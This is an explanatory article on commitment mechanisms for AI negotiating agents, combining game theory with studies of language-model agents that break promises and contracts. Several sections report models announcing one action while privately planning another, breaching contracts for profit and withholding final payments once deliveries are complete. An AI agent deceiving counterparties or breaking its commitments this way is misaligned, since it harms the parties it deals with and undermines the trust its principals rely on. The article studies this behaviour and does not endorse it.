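# Commitment mechanisms for AI agents in repeated negotiation

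## What a commitment is and why repeated bargaining needs one

A commitment mechanism is a device that a party to a bargain uses to limit its own later choices, so that breaking its word becomes impossible or leaves it worse off. A signed contract can work this way, and so can a deposit that the party forfeits if it fails to perform. AI agents are AI systems that negotiate and act for a person or organisation, called the principal. Most run on large language models. They now need commitment mechanisms too, because an agent can promise one thing and do another.

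Agents already bargain over real goods. Trade press reports such as PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026) describe them negotiating supplier contracts. The AI company Anthropic ran *Project Deal*, a one-week marketplace for employees in its San Francisco office. Its Claude models did all the negotiating and struck 186 deals, and the employees then swapped the goods. Anthropic had promised beforehand that the agreed exchanges would go ahead, so no agent had to consider whether another would keep its word. Few markets have such a guarantor, and *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) raises the concern that a lack of credible commitment may itself encourage agents to deceive or manipulate one another.

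### One trade and how it fails

For example, a buyer agent might pay a supplier agent 60 in advance for a batch of parts. The batch is worth 100 to the buyer's principal and costs the supplier's principal 40 to make and ship. Once the money has arrived, the supplier can deliver the parts or keep the money without delivering.

| What happens | Buyer | Supplier | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trade | 0 | 0 | 0 |
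| Buyer pays, supplier delivers | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Buyer pays, supplier keeps the money | −60 | 60 | 0 |

The 60 in the middle row is the surplus, the total gain from a deal compared with no deal. Each side's outside option, what it gets if it walks away, is 0.

Suppose the two meet only once, and no court or other authority enforces the deal. A supplier that cares only about its own payoff keeps the money, because 60 is more than 20. The buyer can predict this, so it does not pay. Both end up with nothing, although a deal could have left both better off. Their strategies form an equilibrium, meaning that no party gains by changing only its own strategy. *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (Myerson 2009) traces the use of equilibrium as a general solution for games to a 1951 paper by John Nash.

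The buyer would learn nothing from the supplier's promise to deliver, because a supplier that meant to keep the money without delivering would make the same promise. Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that are free to send and bind no one. Cheap talk can help two parties who want the same thing, such as to meet at the same loading dock. It becomes less useful as their interests diverge, and *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) reports that leading language models readily break public promises when they gain by it.

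More information would not save the trade either, because both agents already know every number in the table. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) separates such failures, which it calls commitment problems, from those that arise because the parties know too little or misunderstand each other. An agent that reasons better or explains itself more clearly may clear up a misunderstanding, but that does not change the supplier's 60.

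### Gaining by giving up options

The supplier earns 0 because it has the option of keeping the money. If it could give up that option, and the buyer could see that it had, the buyer would pay and the supplier would earn 20.

The central observation of economist Thomas Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) is that a bargainer can profit from having fewer choices. He wrote that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling later recalled that the idea came to him in graduate school, while he was reading reviews of the founding book of game theory. He then spent five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations and saw it at work throughout.

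In his best-known illustration, a buyer values a house at $20,000 and would like to pay $16,000. Saying "I won't go above $16,000" achieves little, because the seller knows that the buyer would. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. Any price above $16,000 would now cost him more than $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him. The seller must therefore accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

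The bet works only if the seller sees it and it is hard to undo. If the seller doesn't see it, the buyer has given up flexibility for nothing. Schelling points out that the seller could offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer, and threaten otherwise to sell at $16,000, which would leave the third party with nothing. If that works, the buyer and seller are back where they started. Much of what can go wrong with commitments between AI agents is that someone can revoke a device that looks irrevocable.

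Schelling also saw that a buyer can commit himself by delegating. If he sends an agent with authority to pay no more than $16,000, and cannot be reached to change the instruction, he is committed about as well as he would be by the bet. A software agent with a price ceiling it cannot alter commits its principal in the same way, as long as the other side can see the ceiling and believes that the principal will not raise it.

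In the house example, the buyer binds himself to take a larger share, a tactic that ends in deadlock if both sides use it. The supplier with the batch of parts instead needs what Schelling calls a promise, a commitment made to the other party in the bargain. A promise is required whenever an agreement leaves someone an incentive to cheat. Schelling's example is a corporation's legal "right" to be sued. No firm wants to be sued, but one that nobody could sue would find it hard to borrow or sign a contract, because it could not make its promises binding. Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, applies both points to future AI systems: the ability to bind oneself can stabilise deals that benefit everyone, and it can also make threats more effective.

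Dafoe and colleagues distinguish "soft" commitment devices, which change the incentives (a fine for non-delivery, for example), from "hard" ones, which remove an action altogether. Some devices let a party bind itself alone, while others, such as contracts, need the consent of several parties. A commitment can also be conditional, meaning that its content depends on what the other side does or has committed to. Conditional commitments are harder to construct but can achieve more. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so an unconditional pledge to cooperate invites betrayal. If a player instead pledges to cooperate if and only if the other does, the other no longer has a reason to betray.

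### Credible, binding and verifiable

People use these three words loosely, and they come apart in practice.

A commitment is credible if the other side has reason to believe that the party making it will keep it. In the example, if the buyer thinks the seller will deliver with probability *p*, paying gains the buyer 100*p* − 60 on average, so it should pay only if *p* is at least 0.6.

A commitment is binding if something prevents a breach or punishes it enough to make it unprofitable. A supplier with a long record of keeping its promises may be credible without being bound by anything. If a supplier would forfeit a large deposit for failing to deliver, but the buyer does not know about the deposit, the commitment is binding but not credible, and the buyer turns down a trade that the supplier would have honored.

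A commitment is verifiable if someone other than its maker can check that it exists and whether the maker has performed it. The remedies available after a breach depend on who can check. Watson and Wignall use a model of buyer-seller contracts in which the buyer observes what the seller has done but a court cannot verify it. Such a buyer can refuse to deal again but cannot collect damages.

The discussion so far concerns an agent that could keep its promise but might prefer not to. An agent can also break a promise because it is unable to keep it. *Empty Commitments* (2026) studies this case for language-model agents, whose abilities depend on how they are deployed. For example, an agent without memory that lasts between sessions may promise to follow up next week and have no means of doing so. Larger penalties do not help in this case, because they do not give the agent the ability it lacks.

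### The hold-up problem

The buyer is in a weak position because it pays first, and from then on the supplier can exploit the payment. Economists call the general form of this the hold-up problem, in which one party sinks money into a relationship and the other takes advantage of that to extract better terms.

Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, gave one of the first accounts of the hold-up problem, using the example of a printing press. The owner installs the press for a publisher who has agreed to pay $5,500 a day. Running costs are $1,500 and the daily share of the investment is $4,000, so the owner just breaks even. The next-best customer would pay $3,500. Once the press is installed, the publisher can claim that business is bad and cut its payment to just above $3,500, and the owner still does better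 by accepting than by switching customers. The publisher can therefore take almost $2,000 a day from the owner. The owner can also threaten to remove the press. This would be illegal, but the threat is believable because even a short interruption badly hurts a newspaper with no other printer available.

The supplier agent can also exploit the buyer without outright theft. Once it has the buyer's 60, it can say that its costs have risen and that it needs another 70, payable on delivery. The buyer does better to agree, because it then loses 30 on the round instead of 60. The supplier makes 90.

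Fear of hold-up also does damage, even when no hold-up occurs. Klein and colleagues observe that parties who fear it invest less in equipment that suits only one partner and spend money on standby facilities they would not otherwise want. The buyer that is afraid to prepay is the extreme case, because the whole surplus of 60 is lost.

### When honesty pays

In repeated dealings, a buyer can stop buying from a supplier that cheats, a remedy that a single trade lacks. Klein and colleagues say that for this to work, the future business the supplier would forfeit must be worth more than what it gains by cheating. A supplier agent can compare the two with a short calculation.

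After each round, let there be a probability δ (the continuation probability) that the two deal again. A supplier that always delivers earns 20 in every round that takes place, so at the start of a round the relationship is worth

V = 20 + 20δ + 20δ² + … = 20 / (1 − δ).

If the supplier delivers today, it gets 20 now and keeps its prospects, for a total of 20 + δV. If it keeps the money, it gets 60 now. With probability *q* the breach comes to light, and the supplier then pays a penalty *B* and loses the relationship. With probability 1 − *q* nothing comes to light and business goes on as before. Delivering is at least as good as cheating when

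20 + δV ≥ 60 − qB + (1 − q)δV.

Moving the terms around gives

40 ≤ q(B + δV).

The 40 on the left is the gain from breach, *g*, which is 60 minus 20. The general no-cheating condition is g ≤ q(B + δV). Checking a single breach is enough, because an agent that can't gain by cheating once and then complying can't gain by cheating repeatedly either.

The condition rests on assumptions that often fail in real trade. It assumes that a detected breach ends the relationship for good, even if the buyer might be tempted to forgive, and that an undetected one leaves it intact. It also assumes there are no false accusations, so a supplier that delivers is never punished. A small firm would always notice that no parts had arrived, so *q* would be 1. In a large firm, a breach can go undetected because the agent that pays may never see the warehouse records, or because the supplier may send a batch with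 defects that surface much later, if at all.

The number of rounds is deliberately left to a probability instead of being fixed. If both sides know which round is the last, the supplier has no future business to protect in that round, so it cheats. The buyer foresees this and does not pay. That makes the round before it the last one that matters, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. Klein and colleagues make this point about their own version of the mechanism.

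Suppose the buyer always notices a breach and there is no penalty, so that *q* = 1 and *B* = 0. The condition becomes 20δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 40, which holds when δ is at least 2/3. A relationship with a continuation probability of 2/3 lasts three rounds on average. The prospect of future business alone can therefore deter the supplier from breaching if the parties expect to deal for at least that long.

With δ = 0.5, V is 40 and future business is worth only 20 to the supplier. Cheating brings in 40, so deterring it takes a penalty of at least 20. If detection then drops to one breach in two, the required penalty more than doubles, to 60, because a supplier that cheats now also has an even chance of keeping the future business it would otherwise have lost.

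A single *q* cannot represent Watson and Wignall's distinction between noticing a breach and proving it. If the buyer notices every breach but can prove only half of them in court, a supplier that breaches always loses the future business but pays the penalty only half the time. At δ = 0.5, the penalty must then be at least 40 to deter a breach.

Schelling also suggested splitting the deal into smaller pieces when future business is worth too little to deter cheating. The buyer could pay 30 for half a batch, check that it has arrived, and then pay 30 for the other half. The supplier can then gain at most 20 by cheating at any point. At δ = 0.5, with every breach noticed, the future business is worth exactly 20, so the condition just holds without a penalty. This works only for goods that keep their value when divided, which machines usually don't.

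The condition specifies when honesty is in an agent's interest. Whether a given agent acts accordingly is an empirical question, since a language model may miscalculate, or may keep or break its word for reasons unrelated to payoffs. Still, we can use the condition to compare very different devices on a common scale.

| Device | What it changes in g ≤ q(B + δV) |
|---|---|
| Repeated dealing | δ, and with it the future business δV |
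| Reputation | The business at stake, which comes to include other buyers who hear of the breach |
| Contracts with payments | B, through a fine for breach, or g, through a bonus for delivery |
| Readable programs and mediators | g, since the buyer's money moves only if delivery is going to follow |
| Third-party checks | q |
| Courts and deposits | B, and the chance that the supplier really pays it |
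| Controlled execution | g, since the supplier can no longer take the money and withhold the parts |

Devices that reduce *g*, the gain from breach, can be the strongest. If a neutral account holds the 60 until the batch arrives, a supplier that ships nothing gets 0 instead of the 20 it would have earned by shipping. Its gain from breach is −20, so the condition holds regardless of the value of future trade. But whoever releases the money must know whether the batch has arrived and is sound, so they now face the difficulty of detecting a breach.

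### Four measures of trustworthy bargaining

Counting broken promises is too narrow a way to judge how trustworthy agent bargaining is. Two agents that never agree to anything never break an agreement, but their principals get nothing. Four questions need separate answers: whether agents do what they agreed to do, how much of the available surplus they realise, how they divide it, and what happens to outsiders.

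The measures can conflict. If the prepayment rises from 60 to 80, the supplier still gains 40 from breach, the cost it avoids by not delivering. But each honest round now earns it 40, so at δ = 0.5 it has 40 of future business to lose, and it delivers without any penalty. Klein and colleagues describe this kind of premium, which makes the relationship worth keeping. Performance is perfect and the agents realise the full surplus of 60, but the buyer's share falls from 40 to 20. A penalty of 20 would secure the same deliveries at the old price, and an honest supplier would never have to pay it.

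Commitments can shift the division more directly. PromptRiskDB's *Commitment* warns that AI assistants better able to commit are more likely to get what they want for their principals, potentially at the expense of others. A supplier agent that credibly refuses any price below 95 leaves the buyer 5 and takes 55. If it then delivers every batch on time, a study that counts only broken promises would record no problem.

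The condition does not account for effects on outsiders. Suppose that making each batch pollutes a neighbour's land and costs the neighbour 70. The two agents share a surplus of 60 per batch, so the three of them together are 10 worse off. The more reliably the supplier delivers, the more often the neighbour bears the cost.

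## What AI agents do with promises nobody enforces

### When a costless message should be believed

Economists think some cheap talk is informative. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much a receiver can learn from a costless message when the sender's interests differ somewhat from the receiver's.

For example, suppose the supplier agent knows how many parts the buyer will need next month, and every number from 0 to 100 is equally likely. The buyer wants to order exactly what it needs, but the supplier always wants it to order 10 more. An exact number is of little use to the buyer because the supplier would inflate it, but a vaguer message can still work. Suppose the supplier says only whether the need is below or above 30, and the buyer then orders 15 or 65, the middle of each range. If the need is exactly 30, the supplier wants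 an order of 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65. Of those two orders, it prefers 15 when the need is lower and 65 when the need is higher, so it has no reason to lie. In Crawford and Sobel's standard case, where each side's loss grows with the square of the error, the supplier's messages can distinguish at most two ranges here. If the supplier wanted the buyer to order 25 or more extra parts, the buyer could learn nothing from its messages.

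Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin's survey *Cheap Talk* (1996) offers two tests for promises and other messages about what the speaker will do. A message is self-committing if the speaker does best by doing what it said once the listener believes it. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. "I will be at the north loading dock" passes both tests when the two parties only want to meet.

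In a single trade, the buyer has two reasons to doubt a supplier's promise to deliver. Once paid, the supplier does better by keeping the money without delivering, and it wants the buyer to believe the promise whether or not it plans to keep it. Repeated dealing fixes only the first problem. If future business is valuable enough that the supplier gains more by delivering, the promise becomes self-committing. But a supplier about to leave the market would still want the buyer to believe it. The promise therefore adds little to the assurance the buyer gets from the value of the relationship.

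This reasoning applies to agents that pursue only their own payoffs and calculate correctly. Language models may do neither, so researchers have had to test how they behave.

### Promises the agents were given

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* tests nine models in six textbook games, with three to five players per group. One is the Diner's Dilemma, in which players split a restaurant bill equally. An expensive dish is worth 10 to a diner and costs 8, and a cheap one is worth 5 and costs 2. Five diners net 3 each if they all order the cheap dish and 2 each if they all order the expensive one. But if only one orders the expensive dish, the others share its cost, so that diner nets 6.80 and the others 1.80. Each diner does better by ordering the expensive dish whatever the others do, so a promise to order the cheap one is as doubtful as the supplier's promise to deliver.

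The researchers assigned each model its promise rather than letting it write one. They told the model what it had "publicly announced" and what the other players had announced, then asked for its real choice. They tested every distinct combination of announcements, asking each question five times and using the most common answer. On average, the models departed from the announcement in 56.6% of cases. Gemini 3 Flash did so most often, at 68.2%, and Qwen3-30B least often, at 29.4%.

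The researchers then sorted the broken promises by who gained, on the assumption that everyone else kept theirs:

- **Win-win:** the agent gains and the group is no worse off. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, one player has to step forward to prevent a disaster. A player who promised to do so can safely hold back if somebody else has promised too.
- **Selfish:** the agent gains and the group loses. A supplier that keeps the buyer's 60 belongs here.
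- **Altruistic:** the group gains and the agent does not.
- **Sabotaging:** neither gains.

When the models could break a promise in a way that benefited everyone, they did so 72.9% of the time. The rate was 38.4% for selfish deviations (those that helped the model at the group's expense), 27.7% for altruistic ones and 19.3% for sabotaging ones. The rate of selfish deviation varied widely. In the Public Goods game, players decide how many of their 5 tokens to put in a pool that grows by half and is then split equally. GPT-5 broke 83% of its promises in this game, while Qwen3-30B broke none.

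The 83% rate of broken promises is what one would expect if the announcement had no influence on the choice. A contributed token returns at most half a token to its owner, so a player who wants the highest payoff contributes nothing. A model that always contributed nothing, whatever it had announced, would break five of the six possible promises, which is 83%. The same is true of the Diner's Dilemma, where a model that always ordered the expensive dish would break half of its promises, and GPT-5 broke exactly half.

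The researchers' analysis of the models' reasoning supports the same conclusion. They had another model, GPT-5.1, grade the explanations that accompanied 20,428 broken promises, on a scale from no mention of the promise to open discussion of deceiving the others. For most of the nine models, most explanations scored low, and the researchers concluded that the models typically pursued payoff without reflection, with little deliberate deception. That may be right, but the evidence is weak. The prompt asked for only "brief reasoning", and the promise was a single line that the model had not written, so a short explanation could leave it out for many reasons.

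A low breach rate is also hard to interpret. In the Weakest Link game, where everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group, Qwen3-30B kept its promise in about 80% of the cases where breaking it would have benefited both the model and the other players. It may have failed to work out what it could gain. That explanation fits the Public Goods game less well, because the gain from contributing nothing is easy to see there.

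### Promises the agents made themselves

The researchers argued that models that break promises assigned to them would probably also break their own. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents make their own announcements and had them meet again.

Five agents played the same game for ten rounds. In each round, each agent first wrote a private plan. The agents then made public announcements in turn, so later speakers could see what earlier ones had said. After seeing all the announcements, each agent chose its action. It then saw what everyone had done and gave each of the others a trust score from 1 to 5, which it saw again before writing its next plan. The experiment covered 126 combinations of game, models and speaking order, with 20 runs of each. In 18 of these combinations, all five agents used the same model. The table shows how often agents in those 18 combinations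 acted against their own announcements.

| Game | How it works | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | Everyone shares the cost of an expensive dish | 96.7% | 26.7% | 98.4% |
| El Farol Bar | Going out pays only if fewer than half go | 49.3% | 36.6% | 98.6% |
| Tragedy of the Commons | Players keep their catch unless the total is too large | 74.2% | 53.8% | 10.1% |
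| Volunteer's Dilemma | One player must step forward | 29.2% | 61.9% | 65.7% |
| Public Goods | Contributing helps the group and costs the giver | 25.5% | 19.8% | 87.6% |
| Weakest Link | The lowest effort sets everyone's reward | 15.3% | 0.0% | 25.0% |

No model was consistently honest or dishonest across games. Farrell and Rabin's tests explain part of the pattern. In Weakest Link, a player who expects the others to make full effort does best by making full effort too, so a promise of full effort is self-committing. Claude kept every announcement in that game and earned the maximum of 5 per round, and GPT-5.2 also had its lowest breach rate there. But the tests don't explain why Llama's lowest breach rate was in the Tragedy of the Commons, where GPT-5.2 broke three announcements in four.

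The share of promises broken also depends on who writes them. In Weakest Link, GPT-5 broke 83% of the promises assigned to it, while GPT-5.2 broke 15% of the promises it wrote itself. In the Diner's Dilemma, GPT-5 broke 50% and GPT-5.2 broke 97%. The comparison is rough because the models and the number of rounds also differ. An assigned promise may be one that no sensible player would make, whereas an agent that writes its own can choose one it expects to profit from breaking.

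Shi and colleagues call a breach premeditated if the agent had privately planned a different action from the one it announced. By this measure, nearly all the breaches by GPT-5.2 and Llama in the Diner's Dilemma were premeditated. Across all 18 single-model groups, the share was about four in five. The main exception was GPT-5.2 in the Volunteer's Dilemma, at 4.5%. When it broke a promise there, it had usually announced what it planned to do, then chose a different action after hearing the others.

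This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that models rarely mention that they are breaking a promise. The prompts may explain the difference. In the later study, the researchers asked the agent to plan what it would do separately from what it would say, which suggests that the two could differ. They also showed the agent its plan again when it made its final choice, which would encourage it to follow the plan. Shi and colleagues also point out that a written plan may not reflect how the model arrives at its action.

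### Whether agents become more honest, and whether that helps

Shi and colleagues saw four patterns over the ten rounds. Some groups broke their announcements at a high rate throughout, as GPT-5.2 did in the Diner's Dilemma. Others quickly became honest. In the same game, Claude broke every announcement in the first round, 6% in the second, and between 12% and 28% after that. Claude's rate of broken announcements fell more slowly in the Tragedy of the Commons, from 95% to 41%. Only GPT-5.2 in the Volunteer's Dilemma became less honest, with its rate rising from 10% to about a third.

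Agents that began keeping their promises did not always cooperate more. When Claude's breach rate in the Diner's Dilemma fell, its payoff stayed at 2, which is what diners get if they all order the expensive dish. The agents had stopped announcing that they would order the cheap one, but their trust scores still rose from 1.0 to 2.9. In the Public Goods game, GPT-5.2 went from breaking 97% of its announcements to breaking 5%, while its payoff settled at about 5, the value of keeping all one's tokens. Claude's breach rate fell similarly, but its payoff rose from 5 to about 6, so its agents must have begun to contribute.

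In the reverse case, agents broke nearly every announcement and did well. Llama agents in the Diner's Dilemma usually announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one. They broke 98.4% of their announcements and earned 2.99 out of a possible 3. GPT-5.2 agents announced the cheap dish, ordered the expensive one and earned 2, but their breach rate was almost the same, so a count of broken promises cannot distinguish the two groups.

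Llama's announcements would still have been a problem in a trade. If a supplier would deliver but says it won't, and the buyer believes it, the buyer doesn't pay and the surplus of 60 is lost.

### When one agent believes the other

Mixing models produced the largest losses. A single Llama agent among four GPT-5.2 agents in the Diner's Dilemma earned 0.82 per round when it announced first, against 2.37 for the others. Among four Claude agents, it earned 0.02, against 2.62. It did even worse when it announced last, after hearing everyone else, earning 0.23 among the GPT agents and −0.10 among the Claude agents. The gaps appeared in the first round and did not close.

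Shi and colleagues attribute this to the models interpreting the same words differently. Llama behaved as if the others' announcements were binding, and ordered the cheap dish when the others said they would. GPT-5.2 and Claude treated the announcements as non-binding and ordered the expensive dish.

The paper's data support this explanation only in part. They include how often each side's actions matched the other side's announcements. Among GPT agents, Llama matched the others' announcements more often than they matched its own, as it should have if the explanation is right. Among Claude agents, the pattern reversed when Llama announced first: Llama matched their announcements 55% of the time, and they matched its announcements 80% of the time. Llama may simply have been more inclined to order the cheap dish, as it did in all-Llama groups. When two Llama agents played with three GPT agents,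 the Llama agents came out ahead by 2.85 per round. So a lone agent can lose badly in a mixed group, but it is less clear that a difference in interpretation is the reason.

The size of the loss also depends on the game. In the Diner's Dilemma, one player's restraint directly lowers the others' share of the bill. In El Farol Bar, a single Claude agent among four Llama agents earned 8.55 per round while they earned almost nothing. But Llama agents also earned almost nothing without Claude, because they mostly stayed at home, so they lost very little when Claude gained.

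The parts trade is closer to the Diner's Dilemma. A buyer agent that took "I will deliver" as a guarantee would prepay 60 to a supplier agent that did not consider the statement binding, and could lose all of it. The buyer's principal would not discover this risk by testing the agent against copies of itself.

### Negotiating a supply contract

An announcement in these games is a single word or number, whereas commercial promises are longer and harder to keep. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) studies a case much closer to the running example. In its ContractSim test, a customer agent and a caterer agent negotiate a contract in ordinary language and then carry it out over 11 weeks, with the customer paying in odd weeks and the caterer delivering in even ones. The caterer has to buy ingredients, and in the harder settings their prices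 vary, some fail to arrive and some spoil. Only the caterer sees these problems. No one enforces the contract, and the two agents cannot talk or renegotiate after signing.

The researchers paired Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol in every combination and ran each pair three times in each of six settings. Of the 162 negotiations, 159 ended in agreement. That rate overstates how well the agents did, because 24 of the accepted deals (15.1%) left a party worse off than it would have been with no deal. This calculation assumes that both sides behave well after the deal, so the fault lay in the terms.

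Uncertainty made good contracts harder to reach. When nothing was random, some pairs negotiated contracts about as good as any two honest parties could find. In one of the two most unpredictable settings, only three of the nine pairs reached contracts that benefited both sides on average.

Many contracts were also hard to keep. Sajja and colleagues counted a contract as feasible if a competent caterer could fulfil it with at least 95% probability, and 77.4% of the contracts met that standard. The models were much worse at judging feasibility as caterers than as customers, even though the caterer is the one who knows about the spoilage and the losses. Depending on the model, 69% to 89% of the caterers' proposals were feasible, compared with over 96% of the customers'.

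A contract can deal with such risks by specifying what happens when something goes wrong. ContractSim recognises four types of clause for this, which let the caterer substitute dishes of equal value, let the customer deduct a shortfall from its next payment, roll a shortfall over to the next delivery, or allow a violation to end the relationship. The agents seldom added any of these clauses unless told to. When told to, they added more, but the contracts became hardly any more complete or easier to fulfil, apparently because the agents did not know which clauses would help.

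A simple rule did better than the models. It starts with an ambitious target, lowers the target towards its outside option as the deadline approaches, and accepts any offer that meets it. The comparison somewhat favours the rule, because the researchers compared its best results from many runs with the models' averages. Still, it shows that a negotiator could get good deals while keeping its information private. The models often had better offers earlier in the conversation but did not accept them.

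### Carrying it out

To study performance separately, Sajja and colleagues wrote 180 contracts of varying difficulty and gave them to the models to carry out. The models always dealt with a computer program. One program kept to the contract until it saw a violation and then stopped dealing. Another never paid or delivered anything. The researchers ran 4,860 games, including those between two programs.

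Against the program that kept its side of the contract, the models breached first in 16% to 90% of games. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate when it played the customer. It typically paid until all the food had arrived and then withheld the last payment. It complied on 83% of turns, or about five payments in six.

The no-cheating condition predicts cheating on the last payment. That payment falls due after the last delivery, so the caterer has nothing left to withhold. With no future business at stake and no penalty, the buyer gains from breaching the contract if it saves any money. The argument that repeated trade unravels when the last round is known also implies that the whole contract should have collapsed, but GPT-5.6 Sol usually cheated only at the end. It might have done worse against a caterer that anticipated this, because the researchers' program that played the caterer did not.

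The results for the caterer's role show what breach was worth. The last column removes any profit made during periods of violation.

| Caterer | Games with an unprovoked breach | Profit | Profit without gains from breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.7% | 53.9 | 41.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 28.9% | 54.7 | 44.9 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 16.1% | 40.7 | 39.5 |
| Program that complies | 2.8% | 49.0 | 49.0 |

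Claude and GPT-5.6 Sol earned more than the compliant program only because they broke the contract. Gemini broke it less often and earned less than the program. The program's own breach rate of 2.8% was due to bad luck with ingredients, so it gives a rough idea of how much breach was unavoidable.

The models breached contracts about as often when a competent party had a 95% chance of fulfilling them as when it had a 55% chance, so difficulty does not seem to explain the breaches. Clauses for bad weeks did not lower the breach rate either. In a preliminary analysis of the models' reasoning, the researchers judged 93.6% of the customers' breaches and 55.6% of the caterers' to be deliberate, so nearly half of the caterers' breaches may have been mistakes. One Claude caterer deliberately stopped delivering when the remaining payments no longer covered its ingredients, because forfeiting the payments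 was cheaper.

The agents were better at protecting themselves, and usually stopped cooperating when the other party cheated from the start. Some were slow to react. Claude as the caterer lost an average of 19.6 before it stopped cooperating, while GPT-5.6 Sol lost nothing.

### Whether the agents were only following instructions

In all three studies, the agents were instructed to maximise their payoff. In the two sets of games, the rules ended with "Your goal is to maximize your final payout", and nothing in the prompt asked the agents to keep their word. An agent that follows such an instruction in a game where the rules don't enforce announcements will break its own whenever it gains by doing so. People also bluff in poker without being dishonest in the rest of their lives.

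ContractSim is a better test because its prompt told the agents to "perform the contract" in a way that maximised their profit or utility. A human employee would probably take this to mean getting the best result within the contract. The models often put profit or utility ahead of performing the contract. But the prompt also called utility the agent's "priority" and noted that the customer could pay $0, so their reading was not unreasonable.

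Further experiments by Sajja and colleagues also support the objection. Breach rates fell to between 2.8% and 13.1% when the prompt told agents not to break the contract first, or told them they would deal with the same party again. Most other additions to the prompt did not significantly change breach rates. So the models could keep a contract when told to, and much of the breach in the main experiment came from the instructions.

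With both additions, the models' utility as customers fell to about that of the compliant program, so they lost what they had gained by cheating. Gemini stayed slightly ahead as a customer, but only because it kept breaking some contracts. As caterers, the models fell well below the program, apparently because they were less skilled at running the business honestly.

Instructions do not fully explain the agents' behaviour, however. The three models playing caterers had the same prompt, but Claude broke the contract more than twice as often as Gemini. In the Diner's Dilemma, Llama agents ordered the cheap dish almost every time although the expensive one always gives a higher payoff, so they were not following the instruction to maximise. Models evidently differ in how much a promise affects their behaviour when the prompt doesn't say whether to keep it. None of the three studies tested models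 without an instruction to maximise.

The objection also does little to reassure the other party. A firm that deploys a purchasing agent is likely to tell it to get the best result it can, much as the researchers did. If the firm also tells the agent to keep its contracts, a supplier usually cannot see that instruction, and the firm could delete it at any time. Sajja and colleagues observe that principals themselves may encourage their agents to cheat for the extra profit. An instruction to be honest therefore has the same weakness as the agent's promise, unless someone outside the firm can check the instruction or the firm has a reason to keep it.

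No one knows how often deployed agents break their promises, and Shi and colleagues warn against using their rates as estimates for real systems. The money in all three studies was imaginary, and no principal faced a lawsuit or an angry customer. ContractSim's agents could not get in touch and explain when a delivery fell through, as most suppliers would do first, and this could make its breach rates too high. On the other hand, the agents faced programs that never tried to talk them into a bad deal or exploit an ambiguous clause, as a real counterparty might. ContractSim's performance tests also used one fixed sequence of random prices and losses in each setting, so a different sequence could change the figures.

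The experiment with repeated dealing is limited because the game ended after 11 weeks, although Sajja and colleagues had told the agents that they would deal with the same party again. The agents were responding to a statement about the future, and they lost no actual business after a breach.

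## Repeated dealing and reputation as enforcement

A supplier that cheats loses future business only if the buyer responds by buying less. The no-cheating condition, g ≤ q(B + δV), assumes the harshest response, known in game theory as grim trigger, in which a detected breach ends the relationship for good.

### How long to punish

If δ = 0.8, the two agents deal for five rounds on average. At the start of a round, the relationship is worth 100 to the supplier, of which 80 (δV) comes from future rounds. If the buyer notices every breach and plays grim trigger, a supplier that keeps the money without delivering gains 40 but loses the future 80, so the supplier delivers.

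After a breach, the buyer does best by continuing to withhold payment, because a supplier that expects no further payments would keep any payment it received without delivering.

Shorter punishments may be too weak. If the buyer skips one round and then pays again, the supplier loses only 16, which is its profit of 20 times the 0.8 chance of another round. Skipping three rounds costs the supplier about 39 and skipping four costs it about 47, so the buyer has to skip four rounds to outweigh the gain of 40.

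A player using tit-for-tat does whatever the other side did last. Here, the buyer stops paying after a breach and resumes once the supplier has delivered. The supplier must therefore send one batch unpaid, which costs it 40 plus the 20 it would have earned. Given the 0.8 chance of another round, its expected loss is 48, which is enough to deter cheating. A supplier that has already cheated would also send the free batch, because doing so costs 40 and restores future business worth 80.

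Forgiveness is useful because some breaches are accidents. In the catering contracts that Sajja and colleagues tested, nearly half of the caterers' breaches may have been mistakes. If one delivery in 20 fails by accident and δ is 0.95, two agents that forgive such failures deal for 20 rounds on average, while a buyer using grim trigger ends the relationship after about 10.

### Why repetition also permits bad outcomes

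Repeated dealing makes honest trade possible but does not guarantee it. Game theorists knew this in the 1950s, before anyone had published a proof, so they call the result the folk theorem. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved a version for players who value the future less than the present. For two players, any achievable pair of average payoffs can result from an equilibrium if both players are patient enough and each gets more than it could guarantee itself.

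In the parts trade, each side can guarantee itself 0 by walking away. At δ = 0.8, grim trigger can support any price from 50 to 100. The supplier earns 10 per round at a price of 50, and its future business is worth 40, just enough to stop it from cheating. The buyer gains nothing at a price of 100. The agents could settle on 99 if both expected a lower offer to end the relationship, since the buyer would rather gain 1 per round than nothing.

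Never trading is also an equilibrium, however long the agents expect to keep dealing with each other. If the buyer expects the supplier to take the money without delivering, the buyer won't pay, so the supplier never gets a chance to show that it would deliver.

Rasmusen (1992) sums up the folk theorem as the claim that an infinitely repeated game has many equilibrium outcomes. The theorem can't be used to predict which one two agents will reach. Agents from different developers may start with different expectations. For example, the buyer may use grim trigger while the supplier assumes the buyer will overlook a late batch.

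### A known last round and a small chance of honesty

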